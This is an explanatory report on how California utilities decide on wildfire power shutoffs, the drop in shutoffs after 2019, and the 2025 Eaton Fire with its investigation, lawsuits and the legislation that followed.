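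But a company can't be sure of that finding. If it leaves a line on in weather that meets its own criteria for a shutoff and the line starts a fire, the decision will be strong evidence against it. The fund may therefore give utilities a new reason to cut power, to show that they were careful. PG&E's largest shutoff came in October 2019, three months after the law passed, but it is a poor test of the fund's effect because PG&E was bankrupt then and didn't pay its initial contribution until the following year.

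The utilities deny that shutoffs are a way to shift their costs onto customers. In its brief in the *Gantner* case, the Edison Electric Institute (2022), the industry's trade association, called shutoffs a critical tool against wildfire risks that are largely outside utilities' control.

A utility can control how well it maintains its lines, and with weaker lines it will need to cut power in milder weather, though the trade association is right that it can't control wind or drought. The Commission's rule against cutting power solely to reduce liability offers little protection, because a company can nearly always point to a real danger of fire as well.

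## How utilities decide whom to cut off, and why shutoffs shrank after 2020

In 2009 SDG&E wanted to apply one set of five criteria to every area in its plan. By 2026 the large utilities were forecasting danger for individual circuits or small patches of land, with wind limits that depended on how each line was built. Shutoffs had also become much smaller. PG&E cut off nearly two million customers in 2019, and in 2024 it cut off 1.9 million fewer than that. Better switches and stronger lines explain part of the drop, but milder weather probably explains much of it.

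### Edison's thresholds

Southern California Edison (SCE) cuts power when both the fire danger and the wind are high. It measures the danger with a fire potential index, which estimates how likely a spark is to grow into a major wildfire. SCE's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 26, 2026 De-Energization Event* (2026) lists the inputs as wind speed, the dryness of the air, the moisture in living plants and in dead twigs and branches, the greenness of the vegetation, and the heat the available fuel could release. SCE forecasts these hourly in squares two kilometres across, then summarises them for each circuit in three-hour blocks.

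The index runs from 1 to 17, and in most of SCE's territory it must reach 13 before the company will cut power. The threshold is 12 on the coast, where SCE calculated that the risk at 13 was significantly higher than elsewhere. It is 11 on Catalina Island, which has few ways out and few firefighters.

The wind threshold depends on the type of line. Covered conductor is wire with an insulating layer, and subtransmission lines run at voltages between those of transmission and distribution lines.

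| Type of line | Sustained wind | Gusts | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, bare wire | 31 mph | 46 mph | Wind can carry debris and branches |
| Distribution, fully covered | 40 mph | 58 mph | Wind may damage equipment |
| Subtransmission | 56 mph | 68 mph | Structural design |
| Transmission | 68 mph or more | 82 mph or more | Structural design |

For some bare-wire circuits, the threshold is the speed that the wind has exceeded only 1 percent of the time in that circuit's history. A few circuits that have had outages in weaker winds have thresholds of 18 to 27 mph.

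SCE's 31-mph threshold for bare wires helps clarify the old dispute about pole strength. A 31-mph wind puts less than a third as much load on a pole as the 56-mph wind in the Commission's construction rules. SCE cuts power at 31 mph because the wind may blow objects into the wires, which stronger poles would not prevent.

Before each windstorm, SCE adjusts these baselines. It lowers them if the fire index is very high, if a patrol finds a defect that crews can't repair in time, or if simulations show that a fire would do great damage. It can lower them further if firefighters are in short supply or a Red Flag Warning is especially severe. Nearly all the adjustments SCE describes make a shutoff more likely. The main exception is for segments where the danger has gone, for example because the land around them burned recently, which SCE can exempt from shutoffs.

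SCE may also cut power before the wind becomes dangerous. It has identified circuits that could start an urban conflagration, a fire that spreads from building to building, in sustained winds above 40 mph. If winds above that speed are forecast, SCE may shut off these circuits once the wind reaches 25 mph or gusts reach 35 mph, provided the wind is still rising. It treats equipment with suspected weaknesses the same way until the utility can inspect or repair it.

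### PG&E's probabilities

PG&E relies more on calculated probabilities. It first checks whether an area meets the minimum conditions listed in its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026).

| Minimum condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Sustained wind | Above 19 mph |
| Relative humidity | Below 30 percent |
| Moisture in small dead fuel, such as twigs | Below 9 percent |
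| Moisture in larger dead fuel, such as branches | Below 12 percent |
| Vegetation greenness index | Below 0.36 |
| Modelled probability that a fire would become catastrophic | Above 0.20 |

These conditions are only a filter, because plenty of breezy summer days could meet them. PG&E then asks how likely its own equipment is to start a catastrophic fire. It multiplies three probabilities for each hour and each hexagon of land, about 0.7 square kilometres in area:

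*P(catastrophic fire) = P(outage) × P(ignition, given an outage) × P(catastrophe, given an ignition)*

Suppose one hexagon has a 2 percent chance of an outage in a given hour, the outage has a 5 percent chance of starting a fire, and the fire has a 20 percent chance of becoming catastrophic. Multiplying these gives a one in 5,000 chance of a catastrophic fire. That is small for one hexagon, but a windstorm can cover thousands of hexagons for many hours.

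PG&E considers a shutoff where its score exceeds 6. A product of probabilities can't exceed 1, so the score must be on a different scale. Unrepaired equipment and dangerous trees nearby raise the score.

An area with a low score can still qualify if a fire there would be very hard to control. PG&E looks for flames longer than 10 feet and for fires that spread faster than about 0.375 mph. This test covers accidents that weather models can't predict well, such as an animal or debris touching a wire. PG&E's contractor Technosylva, which also simulated the 2019 fires for the Commission, simulates more than 100 million fires a day for the company.

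A shutoff also requires that more than 140 hexagons, or about 38 square miles, meet the criteria, so severe danger in a single canyon might not be enough to start one.

The first of the three probabilities comes from a model that PG&E trained on about 650,000 past outages. PG&E's *Predicting Risk, Preventing Impact* (2026) scores the model by the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random hour with an outage than to a random hour without one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. PG&E's model is fairly good at predicting outages caused by vegetation, with a score of 0.84, but it averages only 0.72 across all causes.

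PG&E also applies its formula to more than 30 years of past weather to see how often it would have cut power, and before which historic fires. SDG&E ran a similar test over a shorter period for its 2009 plan. The test is sensible, but PG&E also used the historical record to choose its thresholds, so a good match with old fires doesn't prove that the formula will trigger a shutoff before new ones.

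### San Diego's alert speeds

SDG&E's fire potential index combines wind and humidity with the condition of grasses, living plants and dead fuel. According to SDG&E (2024), in January 2024 the company had an automated forecast for its circuits and 222 weather stations, which it called the densest utility network in the country.

SDG&E uses an "alert speed" for wind on a circuit. After a shutoff, the company says, its meteorologists estimate when gusts will fall to 7 mph below that speed and keep falling, and it uses these estimates to decide which lines to patrol first. The margin makes crews less likely to restore a line just before the next strong gust. Under the 2009 plan, every area would have waited for the wind to fall to the same speed.

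### What people decide

SCE's software compares weather station readings with each circuit's trigger every ten minutes, but an operations team starts the shutoff, often when the wind is still slightly below the trigger and rising. SCE's incident commander, who runs the emergency team, also considers the harm an outage might do and decides when crews may begin restoring power.

At PG&E, the meteorologist in charge recommends whether to cut power, and a company officer makes the final decision. The meteorologist compares the company's forecast with those of federal agencies and, starting 12 hours before the planned shutoff, looks mainly at the weather as it arrives.

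Both companies also use people in the field. Where possible, SCE sends observers with handheld weather instruments at least two hours before the dangerous period. If they see branches or debris flying towards a line, SCE may cut the power early.

### Edison's shutoff of July 26, 2026

At midday on July 24, 2026, SCE activated its emergency team. Its meteorologists expected dry, gusty winds in the mountains of Kern and Santa Barbara counties from July 26. The winds included Sundowners, which blow down the mountains towards the Santa Barbara coast, usually around evening. SCE began warning public safety partners and customers on July 24. Over the next two days the forecast worsened, and SCE added Tulare County and extended the period of danger to July 28.

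SCE warned 5,631 customers but cut off only 65, including four medical baseline customers, all on one circuit. The strongest wind in the areas of concern was 34 mph, with gusts of 46 mph, barely reaching the usual threshold for bare wire. Simulations suggested that a fire could burn up to 5,000 acres.

Most of the other customers kept their power because the dangerous weather didn't reach their lines. SCE also moved about 1,390 customers to neighbouring circuits that weren't at risk, and it used higher wind thresholds on parts of three circuits because they had covered conductor.

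The changing forecast made it hard to warn people on time. SCE added some circuits after the dangerous period had begun, so 1,507 customers got no advance warning that they might lose power. None of them lost power, and SCE had given advance warning to all 65 customers who did. It sent 156,185 messages to customers and public agencies. For part of the event, its website listed 4,193 affected customers in Kern County instead of 2,091.

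SCE opened two community resource centres. The one at Lake Isabella had 36 visitors over three days and the one in Santa Barbara had two. By 10 p.m. on July 28 everyone in Kern County had power, and the event ended at 1 a.m. the next day. Crews found no wind damage on the line. SCE received five complaints and one claim.

### How Edison compares a fire with an outage

To meet the Commission's 2021 rule on quantifying harm, SCE compares the risk of a fire with the harm of an outage about 24 hours before the expected danger. For each circuit, it calculates one score for a wildfire and another for a shutoff, using the same formula:

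*Score = 0.50 × (safety index ÷ 100) + 0.25 × (customer-minutes without power ÷ 2 billion) + 0.25 × (dollars lost ÷ 5 billion)*

It then divides the wildfire score by the shutoff score. A ratio above 1 supports cutting the power.

For a wildfire, SCE bases the safety index on the number of people in the path of a simulated fire, and the dollar figure covers buildings, firefighting and restoring the land at $1,227 an acre. For a shutoff, SCE estimates deaths and injuries from studies of past blackouts, then raises the estimate for circuits where a relatively large share of customers have access and functional needs or are critical facilities. It assumes that each customer is without power for 24 hours and loses $250.

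Take a circuit with 65 customers and a simulated fire that burns 1,000 acres of empty land. Leaving out deaths, injuries and the cost of firefighting, the calculation looks like this:

| | Wildfire | Shutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-minutes without power | 93,600 | 93,600 |
| Dollars lost | $1,227,000 | $16,250 |
| Score, in millionths | 73.1 | 12.5 |

The ratio is 5.8, so the formula strongly favours a shutoff. These are not SCE's figures for its July circuit, but the company reported a ratio above 1 for every circuit it considered.

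The customer-minutes are the same in both columns because SCE assumes that a wildfire would also leave everyone on the circuit without power for 24 hours, so they don't affect which score is higher. This matters a great deal because the formula values one customer-minute at $2.50, or $150 an hour, which is three times the higher of the two hourly costs used earlier to assess PG&E's largest shutoff.

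A more serious problem is that the wildfire score, as SCE describes it, measures the damage a fire would do if one started but leaves out the chance that the line will start one. Multiplying the score by that chance would fix both problems. In this example, the shutoff would then be worthwhile only if the line had at least a 17 percent chance of starting the fire. For a 5,000-acre fire, the threshold would be about 4 percent. Homes in the fire's path would lower it much further, but for remote lines, leaving out the chance of ignition could change whether a shutoff is judged worthwhile.

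PG&E's version counts lost power as a harm of the shutoff but not of the wildfire, so the minutes without power don't cancel out. It also gives extra weight to rare disasters. Its simulated fires last only eight hours, which can seriously understate the damage. For that reason, PG&E's meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below 1.

Neither company decides by the ratio alone. SCE says it bases its thresholds on the view that a fire in high wind and dry vegetation "is not an acceptable risk". If SCE follows that rule, it has mostly decided whether to cut power before it calculates the ratio.

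### The optimal power shutoff problem

Both companies start by identifying the lines that are too dangerous to leave on. Power engineering researchers have studied a different question, known as the optimal power shutoff problem. The goal is to choose which combination of lines to switch off so that customers lose as little power as possible while the total risk from the remaining lines stays below a limit.

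Each line *l* has a fire risk *R* and a switch *z*, which is 1 if the line is on and 0 if it is off. Each place *i* has a demand for power *d*, and *x* is the share of that demand the utility meets. The weight *w* can make power in some places count for more. The objective is to minimise the weighted demand that goes unmet:

*minimise Σ wᵢ dᵢ (1 − xᵢ)*

The main constraints are:

- The total risk of the live lines can't exceed the limit: *Σ Rₗ zₗ ≤ R_max*.
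- A live line can't carry more than its capacity, and a line that is off carries nothing: *|fₗ| ≤ Fₗ zₗ*, where *f* is the flow and *F* the capacity.
- At every point in the network, the power coming in must equal the power going out plus the power customers use.
- The flows must obey the laws of electricity, so the operator can't simply choose a route for the power.

Suppose a substation supplies two towns. Town A needs 40 megawatts and Town B needs 30. The line from the substation to A has a risk of 5, and the line to B has a risk of 4. A third line, which joins the towns, has a risk of 2 and can carry only 20 megawatts, while the other two can carry 70 each. The total risk is 11, and the limit is 7.

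| Lines left on | Total risk | Allowed? | Power lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 11 | No | 0 MW |
| Substation–A and substation–B | 9 | No | 0 MW |
| Substation–A and A–B | 7 | Yes | 10 MW |
| Substation–B and A–B | 6 | Yes | 20 MW |
| Substation–A only | 5 | Yes | 30 MW |
| Substation–B only | 4 | Yes | 40 MW |

The best choice is to switch off the line from the substation to B. This leaves A with all its power, and B gets 20 megawatts through A. A utility that switched off the most dangerous line first would cut the line to A instead and lose twice as much power.

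Every combination of three lines is easy to check, but 50 lines have more than a quadrillion combinations, so researchers use software that can rule out most of them without checking each one.

Some later research gives more weight to power lost in socially vulnerable places. If each megawatt in Town B counts three times as much as one in Town A, losing 10 megawatts in B counts as worse than losing 20 in A. The best choice is then to cut the line to A, even though that doubles the total power lost. Whether this is fairer depends on how well the weights reflect who would suffer, and a town's average income is a poor guide to which residents rely on oxygen machines.

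Another change is to let a line's risk depend on its current, since a heavily loaded wire heats up and sags closer to vegetation. Suppose each megawatt adds 0.01 to a line's risk. Keeping the lines from the substation to A and from A to B on already uses the whole risk limit of 7, so those lines couldn't carry any power. The best choice is again to cut the line to A, for a total risk of 6.7.

Researchers have also trained computer models to produce a switching plan directly, without solving the whole problem again each time the forecast changes. These models can be much faster, but their plans may break the risk limit or overload a line, so an operator would still need to check them.

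In the procedures they describe for 2026, SCE and PG&E judge circuits against thresholds, and then engineers look for customers they can supply by another route. PG&E also studies how switching off transmission lines would affect the rest of the network and consults CAISO, the grid operator. Neither company describes a limit on the total risk of all its live lines.

Optimisation would probably help little on most distribution circuits, where power often has only one path to each customer, and more on the transmission network, where it has many. It would also make the utility's choices harder to explain. Under a shared limit on fire risk, a neighbourhood might lose power because a line 50 miles away had become more dangerous, even though nothing had changed on its own line. Someone would still have to set that limit by judging how much fire risk is worth accepting to keep the power on.

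### How far shutoffs fell

PG&E's first wildfire shutoff, in October 2018, affected about 60,000 customers, and in 2019 it cut off nearly two million. PG&E says it cut off 1.9 million fewer customers in 2024 than in 2019. Subtracting these rounded figures leaves roughly 100,000 or fewer for 2024. One of its last shutoffs that year affected 571 customers, according to PG&E's *PSPS Post-Event Report* (2024).

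Shutoffs began to shrink earlier in the north than in the south. Lost revenue is a rough guide to how many customers lost power and for how long. PG&E's estimated revenue losses from shutoffs were 64 percent lower in 2020 than in 2019, while SCE's were about the same in both years and SDG&E's doubled.

The number of reports is another rough guide to how often utilities cut power, though some reports cover shutoffs that were announced and then cancelled. CPUC's *PSPS Post-Event Reports* lists just one from PG&E for 2022. For 2023 it lists eight from SCE, not counting amendments, and one from SDG&E. Shutoffs were still fairly common in SCE's territory after they had almost stopped in PG&E's.

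Annual totals also depend on how a utility counts customers. In its shutoff of January 7 to 16, 2025, SDG&E cut off 15,103 different customers, but the total is 23,013 if customers are counted each time they lost power. Comparisons between years can therefore be misleading if the counting method changed.

### Why they fell

PG&E credits both its work on the grid and favourable weather for the decline in shutoffs, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The available figures allow a partial answer.

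Switches that let utilities cut power to only part of a circuit clearly helped shrink shutoffs. In January 2025, SDG&E switched off only parts of 11 circuits, which spared 10,609 customers. Switching off those circuits entirely would have made the shutoff roughly 45 to 70 percent larger, depending on how one counts customers who lost power more than once.

The switches are useful only if the utility knows where the wind is strong. SDG&E relied on its weather stations to confirm that strong winds were hitting only parts of those circuits. PG&E had 1,637 stations by 2026 and SCE more than 1,950. The benefit is hard to divide between the stations and the switches, because neither would achieve much alone.

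PG&E cut off 967,700 customers in its largest shutoff of 2019. It estimates that it spared about 533,000 others, or 36 percent of those who would otherwise have lost power, by switching off only parts of circuits. In July 2026 it cut off 5,186 customers and estimates that it spared about 22,784, or 81 percent, through several measures.

The 2026 shutoff was about 187 times smaller than the one in 2019. If PG&E had still spared only 36 percent of customers in 2026, about 18,000 would have lost power, so the better methods made the shutoff about 3.5 times smaller. The remaining factor of about 54 comes from having fewer customers in the danger area, which depends on the weather, the forecasts, the criteria and the condition of the lines. Switches alone therefore can't explain the drop, but because the 2019 storm was far more severe, this comparison can't show how much of the decline over several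 years was due to weather.

Stronger lines reduce the number of customers at risk of a shutoff. SCE has replaced more than 7,800 miles of bare wire with covered conductor since 2018. Raising the wind threshold from 31 to 40 mph lets a circuit stay on in wind with about 66 percent more force. But SCE allows this only where all the wire on a circuit, or on a section it can isolate, is covered, so one bare stretch can keep the lower threshold in place for everyone on that section.

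Burying lines protects them from wind, though customers on a buried line can still lose power if an overhead line supplies it. In January 2025 SDG&E restored some customers before the wind ended by using buried sections, portable generators and microgrids, which are small local networks with their own power supply. PG&E had 13 microgrids in 2026, according to a company filing published by CPUC. It still has about 50,000 kilometres of overhead line in high-threat districts, with more than five million trees that could fall on it.

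Stricter criteria for shutting off power are a less likely explanation, at least at PG&E. wallstreet-online's *Potential for Small, Targeted PSPS Event in Nine Counties*, a company announcement that appears to date from about 2020, gives general thresholds of at least 25 mph for sustained wind and at most 20 percent for humidity. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Tips to Help You and Your Family Prepare* (2021) gives 20 mph and 30 percent, and the 2026 figures are 19 mph and 30 percent. More days meet the current thresholds than would have met the old ones, though PG&E's probability models could still rule out many of those days.

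The best evidence for the role of weather is that very large shutoffs became a possibility again when severe wind returned. In January 2025 SCE considered cutting power to more than 400,000 customers, over twice as many as it had cut off in the autumn of 2019, even though it had spent years covering wires and adding switches. That work probably made the number smaller than it would have been.

### Fast-trip settings

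Utilities have also changed how their lines respond to faults. Normally, protective equipment on a main line waits briefly after a fault so that a fuse on a side line can isolate the problem, and only the customers on that side line lose power. With fast-trip settings, the main line shuts off almost at once. PG&E's settings cut the power within a tenth of a second when a tree limb or other object strikes the line.

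The speed matters because an arc releases more heat the longer it lasts. If the current stays the same, stopping an arc after a tenth of a second instead of a full second reduces the heat by 90 percent. The settings are less useful when a fallen wire draws too little current for the equipment to detect.

Critics object that fast-trip settings replaced announced outages with unannounced ones. Without warning, someone who depends on an oxygen machine has no chance to charge a battery or leave home beforehand.

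The claim that fast-trip settings replaced shutoffs is partly true. PG&E's model accounts for whether these settings are on when it estimates the chance that an outage will start a fire. If the settings lower that chance, they also lower the score PG&E uses to decide on a shutoff. Some customers may therefore keep their power in a windstorm because their line will trip quickly if something hits it.

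But many fast-trip outages don't replace a shutoff. SCE keeps its fast-trip settings enabled on most high-risk circuits throughout the fire season, including many calm days when nobody would order a shutoff. On those days the settings reduce the risk of fire, but they can also turn a small outage into a much larger one.

Suppose a branch hits a side line that serves 100 of the 2,000 customers on a circuit, and repairs or inspections take four hours. With ordinary settings, the fault causes 400 customer-hours of outage. If fast-trip settings shut off the whole circuit, it causes 8,000. Six of these circuit-wide outages in a season would total as many customer-hours as a planned 24-hour shutoff of the entire circuit.

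PG&E's lines often had faults before it introduced these settings. Its records show 650,000 outages over 17 years, or about 38,000 a year, including some that lasted only moments. A small increase in the number of customers affected by each fault could therefore add up to a lot of lost power. Counts of public safety power shutoffs wouldn't include that loss, so the fall in those counts overstates how much more reliable the supply became for people in fire-prone areas.

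## The Eaton Fire and the shutoffs of 2025 and 2026

On January 7, 2025, a fire started beneath SCE's transmission towers in Eaton Canyon, in the foothills north-east of Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses, mostly in the suburb of Altadena. SCE had shut off a few local circuits that afternoon because of the wind but had left the canyon's transmission lines on. Investigators later traced the fire to a tower on a line that had been out of service since 1971.

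### What Edison switched off and left on

Twelve distribution circuits supply Altadena. SCE shut off two of them just after 3:30 p.m. and two more by 9:46 p.m., but never shut off the other eight, according to *5 takeaways from NPR's investigation into the role of distribution lines* (Eisner and McMillan, 2025). The timeline below combines these findings with wind readings from the Los Angeles Times' *Altadena winds weren't strong enough to warrant Edison shutting off transmission lines*.

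| Time on January 7 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | Fault on a distribution line in Altadena |
| 2:20 p.m. | 63-mph gust at SCE's Eaton Canyon weather station |
| Just after 3:30 p.m. | SCE shuts off two Altadena circuits |
| About 4:20 p.m. | Sparks from electric meters start a small fire in west Altadena |
| About 6 p.m. | 59-mph gust at the weather station |
| 6:11 p.m. | First report of the Eaton Fire |
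| 6:42 p.m. | Second distribution fault in Altadena |
| 9:30 p.m. | 70-mph gust at the weather station |
| About 9:38 p.m. | Third distribution fault |
| By 9:46 p.m. | SCE has shut off two more circuits |

Steven Powell, SCE's chief executive, said soon after the fire that winds usually have to reach 60 to 80 mph before the company considers cutting transmission lines, and that its readings were lower. The gust at 2:20 p.m. was within that range, but by Powell's account the company would only consider a shutoff at those speeds. The station is at the southern end of the canyon park, while the tower is up in the hills, where the wind may have been stronger or weaker.

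SCE doesn't appear to have lowered its thresholds since. Its July 2026 report gives transmission thresholds of at least 68 mph for sustained wind and 82 mph for gusts. Even the 70-mph gust more than three hours after the fire began would fall below the gust threshold. With the same readings today, SCE would shut off the lines only if it had lowered the threshold beforehand, as it can for suspected defects or extreme fire danger.

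The decision on the local circuits is harder to assess. A 63-mph gust is far above the 46-mph threshold for bare distribution wire in SCE's 2026 report. But one station can't measure the wind on every street, and SCE also requires a high fire index before it cuts power. Some of the eight circuits may have had covered wire or run through areas that SCE considered less likely to burn.

### Faults in Altadena before the fire

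Eisner and McMillan obtained the fault times from Whisker Labs, a company that monitors electrical faults to warn people about house fires. They also obtained dispatch records from the county fire department. Firefighters went to Altadena at least 35 times that day for fallen or arcing wires, and 30 of those calls came before 6 p.m.

One call was to Catherine Road, in west Altadena, where Tom Ware lived. Ware said his lights flickered and his electric meters sprayed sparks that set fire to the ground beyond his yard. He and his tenant fought the fire with garden hoses until firefighters arrived and helped put it out. The tenant's unit caught fire again hours later, after the family had left, and burned down.

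These findings show that lines SCE had left on were failing for hours. They don't contradict the official account of how the Eaton Fire began, and nobody has shown that the local faults added much to the destruction. People who called about fallen wires weren't necessarily reporting fires. But satellite images suggest that the main fire didn't reach west Altadena until after 5 a.m. on January 8, so a local ignition could have mattered there. Eighteen of the 19 people who died were in west Altadena, according to ABC News' *Southern California Edison equipment blamed for 2025 Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026).

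Raj Roy, SCE's vice president of distribution operations, replied that the company cuts power only when the fire risk warrants it, because outages affect customers. He said the company believed it had carried out its shutoffs appropriately.

Whisker Labs estimated that distribution lines across the Los Angeles region faulted more than 200 times that day and transmission lines more than 50 times. Most of those faults evidently didn't start a major fire, which fits the earlier evidence that only a fraction of line failures do.

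### What the investigators found

The county fire department's arson unit and Cal FIRE spent 18 months investigating the fire with help from electrical and metallurgical experts. On August 4, 2026, they concluded that electrical arcing on the out-of-service SCE tower had caused the fire, according to the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports* (2026). The department redacted the reports, partly because the district attorney was still reviewing the evidence.

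LAist's *Edison equipment caused deadly Eaton Fire, LA County Fire investigators conclude* (2026) reported that two arcs in quick succession threw off hot metal particles, which landed in dry vegetation at the foot of the tower. The vegetation was burning twelve seconds later.

SCE's position had changed considerably by then. In January 2025, Powell said the company's data showed nothing abnormal in the 12 hours before the fire. SCE later disclosed a momentary increase in current on its canyon lines at about the time the fire started. In late July 2026, Pedro Pizarro, the chief executive of SCE's parent company, Edison International, told investors that no other viable explanation had appeared. The following week, he said that exactly how the fire sparked may never be known (Stone, 2026, *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked*).

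The fire burned about 14,000 acres and destroyed or damaged more than 600 buildings per 1,000 acres, compared with about 118 for the Camp Fire. A fire that reaches a suburb can therefore do far more damage for its size than the averages used to judge the 2019 shutoffs would suggest.

### How a disconnected line can carry current

Lawyers for the fire victims allege that the idle line arced because a surge on a nearby live line created a magnetic field that briefly re-energized it, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026). SCE disputes parts of the sequence of events, but the physical effect is well understood.

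An electric current produces a magnetic field around its wire. When the current changes, so does the field, and a changing field creates a voltage in any other wire that runs alongside. Alternating current changes all the time, so this happens continuously. The size of the voltage is

*V = 2π f M I*

where *f* is the frequency of the current (60 hertz in the United States), *I* is the current in the live wire, and *M* measures how strongly the two wires are coupled. *M* grows with the distance they run side by side and shrinks as they move apart.

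When an idle wire runs 30 metres from a live one over ordinary soil, each ampere in the live wire induces very roughly a quarter of a volt per kilometre in the idle wire. If a fault sent 10,000 amperes through the live wire and the two ran side by side for five kilometres, the voltage induced along the idle wire would be about 12,500 volts. These figures are illustrative and were not measured in Eaton Canyon.

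The effect is much weaker in normal operation. A transmission line has three wires whose currents rise and fall at different moments, so their magnetic fields largely cancel. A fault on one wire upsets that balance and can also multiply the current. An idle line could therefore stand beside live ones for decades without trouble, then arc moments after a fault miles away.

A voltage produces a steady current only if the current has a complete path. If the idle wire is connected to the ground in two places, current can flow along the wire and return through the earth. It may arc at a corroded joint or a small gap. An ungrounded wire can still pick up a charge from the electric field of live wires nearby, which is one reason crews ground a disconnected line before they touch it.

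A disconnected power line can still carry current if it runs close to a live one. This can happen during a shutoff if a utility cuts the local circuits but leaves the transmission lines on. The danger is probably small on most distribution circuits, which rarely run close to transmission lines for long. It is greatest on old transmission corridors, where several lines may share the same route for miles.

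A public safety power shutoff of the idle line would have had no effect, because the line was already off. SCE could have removed the danger by taking down the wires, improving their grounding, or cutting power to the live lines next to them. If the lawyers are right, the wind threshold for shutting off those live lines was also based on the wrong risk. SCE bases it on how much wind the structures can withstand, but a surge on a line with undamaged towers can still make a neighbouring line arc.

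### Why transmission lines are harder to cut

When a utility cuts one transmission line, the electricity moves to the others.

Suppose three identical lines carry 400 megawatts each into a city, and each can safely carry 500. If the utility shuts one off, the other two must carry 600 each. Their current rises by half, and since heating is proportional to the square of the current, they produce 2.25 times as much heat. The metal expands and the wires sag towards the trees. To keep the two lines within their limits, the operator would have to cut off 200 megawatts of demand, possibly in places with no wind.

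CAISO, the grid operator, studied this problem for the Los Angeles area in March 2022. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison knew before Eaton fire that cutting power risked igniting blaze* reported that cutting a few key lines, including some through Eaton Canyon, could have a "Direct Load Impact" of 900 to 1,000 megawatts. The newspaper described this as a surge, but the phrase more likely means demand that would lose its supply, which is a separate problem from overloading other lines. Cody Warner, an energy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said the study found both problems.

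CAISO approved a $17.3 million project to put higher-capacity wire on one crucial segment and upgrade substation equipment. Warner said the project would have allowed SCE to shut off the canyon lines without the overload. But the work was repeatedly delayed, which SCE blamed on late materials and the difficulty of scheduling outages in a large city. A July 2024 document listed a completion date of June 2025, and after the fire SCE expected to finish in May 2025.

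In a 2022 presentation, CAISO also said the problem could be avoided without building anything by leaving one or more of the critical lines on during a shutoff. That would have prevented about 100 percent of the lost demand it had identified. The critical lines included the ones through Eaton Canyon.

The study doesn't show why SCE left the lines on that January 7. SCE said the study had no effect on its decision, which it based on wind speed and other conditions, and CAISO said it had designed the study for planning new equipment. Nothing published contradicts them. The delay still mattered, because if SCE had wanted to shut off the lines, it might have had to black out a large part of the region or risk overloading other lines during the windstorm.

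By a rough calculation, such a blackout could sometimes be worth it. If the average customer, counting businesses, uses two kilowatts, 1,000 megawatts is the demand of about 500,000 customers. Twenty-four hours without power would cost them $120 million at $10 per customer per hour, or $600 million at $50, the two rates used earlier for PG&E's largest shutoff. A fire that destroyed 9,000 buildings worth $1 million each would cause a loss of $9 billion. The shutoff would break even if it removed a 1.3 percent chance of such a fire at the lower rate, or a 6.7 percent chance at the higher one.

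SCE had no way to know that the chance was that high. It runs many transmission lines through windy hills, and until then few had started a disaster. In 2019, a transmission line left on during a shutoff had started the Kincade Fire, a major fire, but SCE's line was idle. The calculation also leaves out any fire that an overloaded line might start.

### The lawsuits and Edison's defence

In July 2026, more than 10,000 people were suing SCE. By autumn, SCE and its parent company faced about 2,000 lawsuits from 38,000 plaintiffs, according to a company filing cited in *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'* (DiGangi, 2026). The US Department of Justice has also sued.

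The first trial will be about inverse condemnation, the California doctrine under which a utility may have to pay for a fire even if it was careful. SCE argues that the doctrine covers only property in public use, and that the line, which had served no customers since 1971, no longer qualified. SCE also blames overgrown brush and water system failures for some of the damage, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Rejects Blame for LA Fire Tied to Tower Idle Since 1971* (2026). In separate claims, SCE accuses county agencies of sending evacuation warnings too late.

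Insurers, who had paid billions of dollars to property owners, asked Judge Laura Seigle to rule against SCE without a trial. They pointed to two faults recorded on SCE's equipment that night, which matched two flashes filmed at the tower. The judge tentatively refused at a hearing on August 11, as Claims Journal's *Edison Judge Balks at Holding Utility Liable for LA Wildfire* (2026) reported.

In October she refused SCE's request as well. She wrote that the company had cited no authority for the idea that a line built to serve the public stops being a public improvement when it is idle. A jury trial on the dispute is set for January 25, 2027.

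If SCE's argument succeeded, a utility would face stricter liability for a line that supplies customers than for one it had abandoned on the same hillside, which would weaken its reason to take old lines down. The victims could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove it.

How much SCE's shareholders pay depends largely on whether the Commission finds that the company acted prudently, since the Wildfire Fund covers most of a large loss. The trial won't settle the amount. In a prudence review, the Commission could consider the idle tower, the delayed upgrade and the decision to leave the lines on.

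SCE has meanwhile urged victims to use its own compensation programme. By early August 2026 it had offered more than $775 million to over 4,000 applicants. Some survivors were unimpressed, including Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire. He told LAist he was angry that SCE still hadn't accepted responsibility.

### Anger about power left on

Opponents of SDG&E's plan in 2009, and many of PG&E's critics in 2019, complained about outages. But on January 7, 2025, Altadena residents called SCE and begged it to turn the power off, according to the Los Angeles Times. Marisol Espino, whose house burned down, told NPR that most residents didn't believe SCE's claim that there was nothing it could have done.

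Californians haven't necessarily come to like shutoffs. People who have just lost their homes will naturally wish the company had cut the power, just as people with spoiled food may wish it hadn't. But a utility can now expect public anger for leaving lines on as well as for shutting them off, and only leaving them on is likely to bring 2,000 lawsuits.

### Senate Bill 256 and the liability plans

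State Senator Sasha Renée Pérez introduced Senate Bill 256 in February 2025, a month after the fire. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 256* (2025), as amended that March, proposed sending shutoff warnings through the Emergency Alert System, which would reach tenants and visitors as well as account holders. The alerts would describe the affected area and estimate when power would return, with daily updates.

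The bill would also require utilities to place a representative in the state's regional emergency centres and to hold yearly workshops with local fire departments. Its most expensive provision would require every investor-owned utility to join a currently voluntary state programme for burying power lines. That programme covers distribution lines, so it would not apply to a transmission tower like the one in Eaton Canyon.

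None of these provisions would change who decides to cut the power, or when. Existing law requires utilities to have procedures for shutting off transmission lines when doing so could affect the people who depend on them, but it does not specify a wind speed for shutoffs.

By the summer of 2026 the legislature was focused on who pays for fires. A broad package backed by Governor Newsom and the utilities collapsed, and a few weeks later, in August, the legislature failed to pass a narrower plan. Utility shares fell sharply. In September Pizarro called for a special session before Newsom leaves office in January, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Pushing for Wildfire Liability Deal Before Lawmakers Depart* (2026). At the end of October he warned about the cost of a delay into 2027.

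A limit on what utilities owe would also weaken one of their main reasons to shut off power.

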